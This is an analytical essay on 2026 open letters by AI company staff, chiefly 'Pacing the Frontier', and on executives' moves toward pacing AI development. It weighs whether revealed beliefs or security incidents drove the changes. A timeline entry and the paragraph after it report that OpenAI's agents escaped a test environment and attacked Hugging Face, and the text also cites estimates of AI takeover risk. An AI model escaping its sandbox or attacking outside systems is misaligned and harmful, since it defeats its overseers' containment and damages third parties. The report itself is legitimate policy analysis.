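In February 2026, staff at Google and OpenAI signed an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided". It concerned military uses of AI, not catastrophic risk, but it dealt directly with what rivals believe about each other. The US Department of War was pressing Anthropic to drop limits on the use of its models. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* reports that the signers asked the leaders of Google and OpenAI to stand together and refuse to let the military use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight. They accused the government of trying to divide the companies "with fear that the other will give in". A joint list of signers is an obvious answer to that tactic because it shows staff at each company that people at the other object too, though the request was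 addressed to the leaders.

The open letter's organisers verified every signer and let people withhold their names, which about half did. Lee (2026) gives an early count of 176 signers from Google, which has about 187,000 employees, and 47 from OpenAI, which has thousands. The total later reached nearly a thousand, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits*.

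Altman told his staff in a memo that OpenAI would draw the same red lines as Anthropic. Yet OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon hours after Anthropic's negotiations collapsed, and seemed to accept terms that Anthropic had rejected, according to Fortune (2026). Amodei called OpenAI's approach "safety theater". In March, employees of Google and OpenAI backed Anthropic in court. The letter had shown that some staff at rival companies agreed, but their chief executives made the decision.

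### Pacing the Frontier

*Pacing the Frontier*, the largest statement by company staff, came out on 28 July 2026. It says leading AI companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then advance faster than people can understand or control them. It says society "may need the option to buy time", but every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and the tools for slowing down together don't exist. The signers therefore ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

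The statement signed by AI company employees asks for a way to slow AI development but leaves open whether anyone should use it. ABC7's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) wrongly reported that staff had urged the government to slow development. Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) described the request correctly and quoted Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers and said that "they don't want a pause".

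The list that akrolsmir copied on the first day had 1,134 signers, of whom 867 gave their names. Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to “deliberately pace” development* (2026) counted 1,273 on 30 July, and Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) gave 1,324 on 2 August. The list had therefore grown by 17% since the first day, which is weak evidence against the idea that many employees had kept quiet only because they thought they were alone. If they had, seeing a long list of colleagues should have led many more people to sign. The evidence is weak because the organisers may already have reached most of the people likely to sign, and some early signers probably knew that colleagues were signing too.

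In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Zvi quotes Andrew Trask's estimate of the share of each company's staff who had signed by the first evening. Trask took the employee counts from LinkedIn.

| Company | Signers | Staff on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

The Google figure is the least reliable because it counts some signers who work outside DeepMind, for example at Google Cloud, but its denominator of 10,219 is a small fraction of Google's workforce. The share of DeepMind staff who signed is therefore probably below 1.9%. For Google as a whole, the share is about 0.1%.

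Senior people signed the letter at a much higher rate than the rest. Senior signatories included Amodei and several of Anthropic's other founders, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed the letter as companies. OpenAI said AI development might one day accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the letter's wording, according to Axios.

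This support makes the letter better evidence of what the two companies are willing to say in public, but weaker evidence of what their staff privately think. An OpenAI employee risked little by signing a text that her employer had helped to write. At Anthropic, some employees may even have felt they ought to sign because the chief executive had. The gap between 9.8% and 3.3% could therefore reflect different levels of worry, different leaders or more energetic recruiting of signatories.

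The 62 signers at Meta had less encouragement from the company's leadership. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports that on the day Meta's chief scientist signed, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg complained that rival companies' talk was "overwhelmingly filled with doom". Rivals trying to predict what Meta would do had to decide which of the two men to believe, knowing that Zuckerberg runs the company.

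John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines and the first name on the list, wrote that he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". After a week of news coverage, executives at every frontier developer could assume that their counterparts had heard of the letter and knew that senior people elsewhere had signed it. They could infer that many of those people wanted the option of slowing down, but they still could not know that a rival would do so.

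Jeff Klingner, an engineer at Google, wrote that coordination becomes possible once people in China, in the US and at the various companies all see that the others also think "we need to slow this down". The letter doesn't establish that shared view, because many signers didn't hold it. It also drew few signers from outside the largest US AI companies. All but 18 of the first 1,134 worked at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google or Meta.

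### What a signature leaves out

Seventy of the first 1,134 signers added a public comment, and the comments show that people with very different views signed the same text. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic didn't believe the current pace was dangerous yet. Danny Sawyer of Google thought pacing could do more harm than good, but preferred a careful plan to one improvised in a crisis. Nate Kratzer of Meta expected AI to turn out well but still took the chance of catastrophe seriously. David Clyde of OpenAI was afraid of every future he could see without a negotiated slowdown soon, and his colleague Micah Carroll thought an indefinite ban might be needed.

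A reader who knew only that these five people had signed could not tell their views apart. A signature doesn't show how likely the signer thinks catastrophe is, or whether they want to slow down now, later or only if something goes wrong.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute criticised the letter for this vagueness. He suspected that "emerging risks" would make readers think of today's hacking incidents, while signers had in mind AI systems that replace humanity. Zvi agrees that the phrase is ambiguous but thinks it was the right choice, because blunter wording would have lost important signers. A vague letter signed by 1,300 people is better for persuading a government to start work, but a company deciding whether its rivals would stop would learn more from ten signatures under "I would halt our next training run if you halted yours".

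The letter also doesn't show what the people who didn't sign believe, because it records only agreement. They made up about 96% of staff at the three companies in Trask's estimate. Some must disagree with the letter, but others may have been on holiday, disliked petitions, wanted something stronger or never heard of it, so it's a mistake to count them all as disagreeing.

The letter changed some expectations. Zvi called it evidence that support was stronger than he and others had thought. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo became more optimistic that the world would choose a cautious path, largely because of that day's news. Both follow the industry closely, so if they underestimated how many insiders would sign, people at rival companies may have too.

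### A resignation and a number

In September Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned and accused the leading companies of "gambling with our lives". His post drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, backed him publicly, putting the chance of human extinction within the next decade at over 10% and saying that Anthropic still had no plan to keep superintelligence under human control.

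Hubinger's statement is more specific than any of the letters, because it gives an outcome, a deadline and a minimum probability. It also carried some risk for him, since he was criticising his own employer weeks before a share offering that could value it at $2 trillion. But when he wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", he was also making a claim about his colleagues' beliefs. He is well placed to judge them, but a survey would be better evidence.

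Coxon and Hubinger both signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July, as did Hadfield, who saw no danger in the current pace. Two months later, Coxon had quit, and Hubinger had announced a risk of extinction higher than the risk of a crash most people would accept on a flight. Both men were extremely worried about the same company, but Hubinger stayed. Rivals who want to predict what a worried colleague or competitor will do therefore need to know more than how worried he is.

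Paul Christiano, who joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation that month, thinks the chance of an AI takeover would be roughly a coin flip if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could. He hopes they will do better, but considers the risk exceptionally high even with realistic policies, and thinks the world should probably slow down now. These views come from the introduction to *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026), which summarises his November lectures. He was speaking only for himself, not for OpenAI.

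### What the chief executives said and did

Before September, the heads of the leading companies had mostly talked about slowing down as a future possibility. Altman said in July that he had talked with White House officials about the need to pace AI. Hassabis wanted a body to review models before launch, and a Google researcher who signed the July letter listed him among the leaders who publicly supported the ability to slow down.

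In early September the New York State Assembly (2026) published a statement in which the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on AI companies to agree immediately on a joint framework for pacing.

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow the improvement of AI capabilities so that work on the risks can keep up. Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, calls this a real reversal but notes that Amodei still considers the 2023 public call for a pause premature. Amodei proposed three steps, described in NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI*: companies should let outside evaluators work inside them with employee-like access, companies in democracies should agree on safety standards and limits, and governments should seek a global agreement that includes China. Anthropic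 committed to the first step without waiting for others.

The Indian news agency ANI reported that Altman agreed on the need to pace frontier development and promised that OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, posted "Dario is right". Zuckerberg suggested an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat.

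A rival can learn almost nothing from Musk's three words about what xAI would do. Altman's pledge is more useful because outsiders can check it, and by early December they had begun to. Zvi writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies were letting evaluators in but not giving them the full access they had promised, partly to protect trade secrets. This is progress since the summer, but it also shows that even two willing companies can find a modest promise hard to keep.

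Anthropic also slowed some of its own work. On 30 November, Amodei set out principles for legislation and described Anthropic's voluntary measures in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), it had also paused general releases of new frontier models and, for 14 days after training one, would not let it work on its successors, except on safety. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

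Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If he is right, Anthropic lost a good part of any lead it had, so the delay is stronger evidence of worry than an essay. But outsiders can't be sure that Anthropic would otherwise have been ready to start training in November.

Its rivals did not obviously follow. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Zvi notes in *AI #196* that OpenAI released new versions of its Astra and Sol models, but also published a measure of its progress in training and proposed that companies use such figures for pacing. In the summer, OpenAI had paused its biggest training run for a few weeks to tighten security after finding that Astra was extremely good at hacking. But 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026) reports that safety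 testers later told OpenAI they couldn't tell whether Astra was safe, and that OpenAI released it anyway.

Competition law may explain some of the gap between words and actions. Companies that agree with each other to hold back their products risk an antitrust case, and Amodei has suggested that governments may need to grant limited exemptions. In November the lawyers Seul, Kully and Serafino (2026) advised the companies on this risk in *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts*. But competition law doesn't explain the whole gap, because no antitrust rule stops a company from delaying its own model, as Anthropic did.

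Another obstacle is that leaders rarely say what they would do if everyone else agreed. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* quotes Amodei still calling a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI will bring great benefits and that he believes it can be built safely. If China paused too, only the first reason would disappear. Zvi wants him to say plainly whether he would favour a pause that included every relevant party. Rivals need that answer to work out whether the companies are in an assurance game or a prisoner's dilemma.

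### Beliefs or incidents

The summer's security incidents or the progress of AI itself could also explain the changes that followed the letters, so the order of events doesn't show that the letters caused them.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 4 June | Anthropic calls for a globally coordinated way to pause, citing AI's growing role in AI research |
| 21 July | OpenAI reveals that its agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face |
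| 28 July | Staff publish *Pacing the Frontier* |
| August | OpenAI keeps its biggest training run on hold |
| September | Coxon resigns; Amodei publishes his first essay; OpenAI matches the evaluator pledge |
| 30 November | Amodei announces the delay to Anthropic's next model |

The incidents are the best explanation for OpenAI's pauses. Altman said the attack on Hugging Face was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and that it forced OpenAI to pause training. Amodei said he changed his mind because of the attack and because AI had begun to speed up AI research across the industry. He did not cite other people's opinions as a reason.

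But incidents can't fully explain why developers want to slow down either. Anthropic asked for a way to pause almost seven weeks before OpenAI disclosed the attack, because of what AI was already doing in Anthropic's own research. Amodei also said that no safety or security incident triggered the delay he announced in November.

The evaluator pledge is the best evidence that revealed beliefs influence other developers. OpenAI made it in response to a public commitment by its rival Anthropic, and no new disaster explains the timing. But OpenAI may simply not have wanted to look less careful than Anthropic. Amodei describes this kind of pressure. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies then become much more interested in those practices.

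Neither explanation fits Google well. Its staff signed the letter and its leaders saw the same incidents, yet it kept releasing models. Its leaders may have been less worried than Amodei, or just as worried but unwilling to fall behind.

The two explanations also overlap. The attack on Hugging Face was evidence about AI, but it was also a public event, and everybody in the industry saw everybody else react to it. In that way it resembled Yudkowsky's fire alarm, and afterwards more than a thousand insiders found it acceptable to put their concern in writing. The rest looks more like Grace's account. There were warnings before the attack and a cautious letter after it, and a few people took bigger risks in September, but there was no moment when everyone acted at once.

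Nobody appears to have asked staff, before and after the letter, how large they thought the risk was and what they thought people at other companies believed. The answers could have helped to separate the explanations. If the letter worked by revealing beliefs, staff should have changed their guesses about people at other companies while their own estimates of the risk stayed the same. If the attack was the cause, their own estimates should have risen.

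### The charge of self-interest

Many people doubt that the warnings are sincere. Some dismissed Hubinger's estimate as fear marketing before Anthropic's share offering, on the theory that people will want to buy a product they think is powerful enough to end the world. Former Microsoft executive Steven Sinofsky wrote of the July letter, "It is their company. They could just stop," according to The Next Web.

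A more serious accusation is that big companies want rules that only they can afford to follow. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, says that Amodei's proposals would let established developers write the rules and keep others out. TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) reports similar worries and the complaint that talk of doomsday distracts from harm AI is doing now. It also quotes Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, who considers "capture and centralized control of AI" the biggest danger.

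The other side had financial interests too. Four days before the July letter, Microsoft and more than 200 other companies defended open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and warned against concentrating AI in a few hands. Willison points out that Anthropic, which had publicly worried about the misuse of such models, did not sign. OpenAI eventually supported both letters.

The history fits poorly with the theory that warnings of extinction are marketing. In February 2015, before OpenAI existed and when he had no AI product to sell, Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". If fear of extinction sold AI, the largest technology companies would probably encourage it too, but Satya Nadella of Microsoft told WIRED in 2023 that he was "not at all worried", and Zuckerberg has complained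 about predictions of doom for years. It is also hard to see what publicity the 267 anonymous signers of the July letter gained, or how an employer profits when its own head of alignment research says it has no plan.

In his objection, Sinofsky doesn't account for the disadvantage of slowing down alone, though an insincere company would point to that disadvantage too. Anthropic did slow down alone, but only for six weeks, so its delay is a partial answer.

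The accusation that AI companies seek rules that favour them is harder to dismiss because it can be true even if nobody is lying. Amodei may honestly fear a catastrophe and also favour a law that happens to benefit Anthropic. His proposed waiting period would bind Anthropic as well as its rivals, but slowing every company down helps whichever one is ahead when the rule takes effect. Some signers of the July letter shared the critics' concern. Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI wrote that he was "firmly opposed to regulatory capture", and Luke Drago of Thinking Machines warned that many proposals for a pause would concentrate control of AI. People can judge a proposed rule by what it requires and whom it exempts without deciding whether its author is sincere.

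Sincerity matters more to other developers. If executives at Google or in China think Amodei's warnings are a sales pitch or a trap, they won't expect him to keep his side of an agreement. His warnings also won't persuade them to slow down, even if he is sincere.
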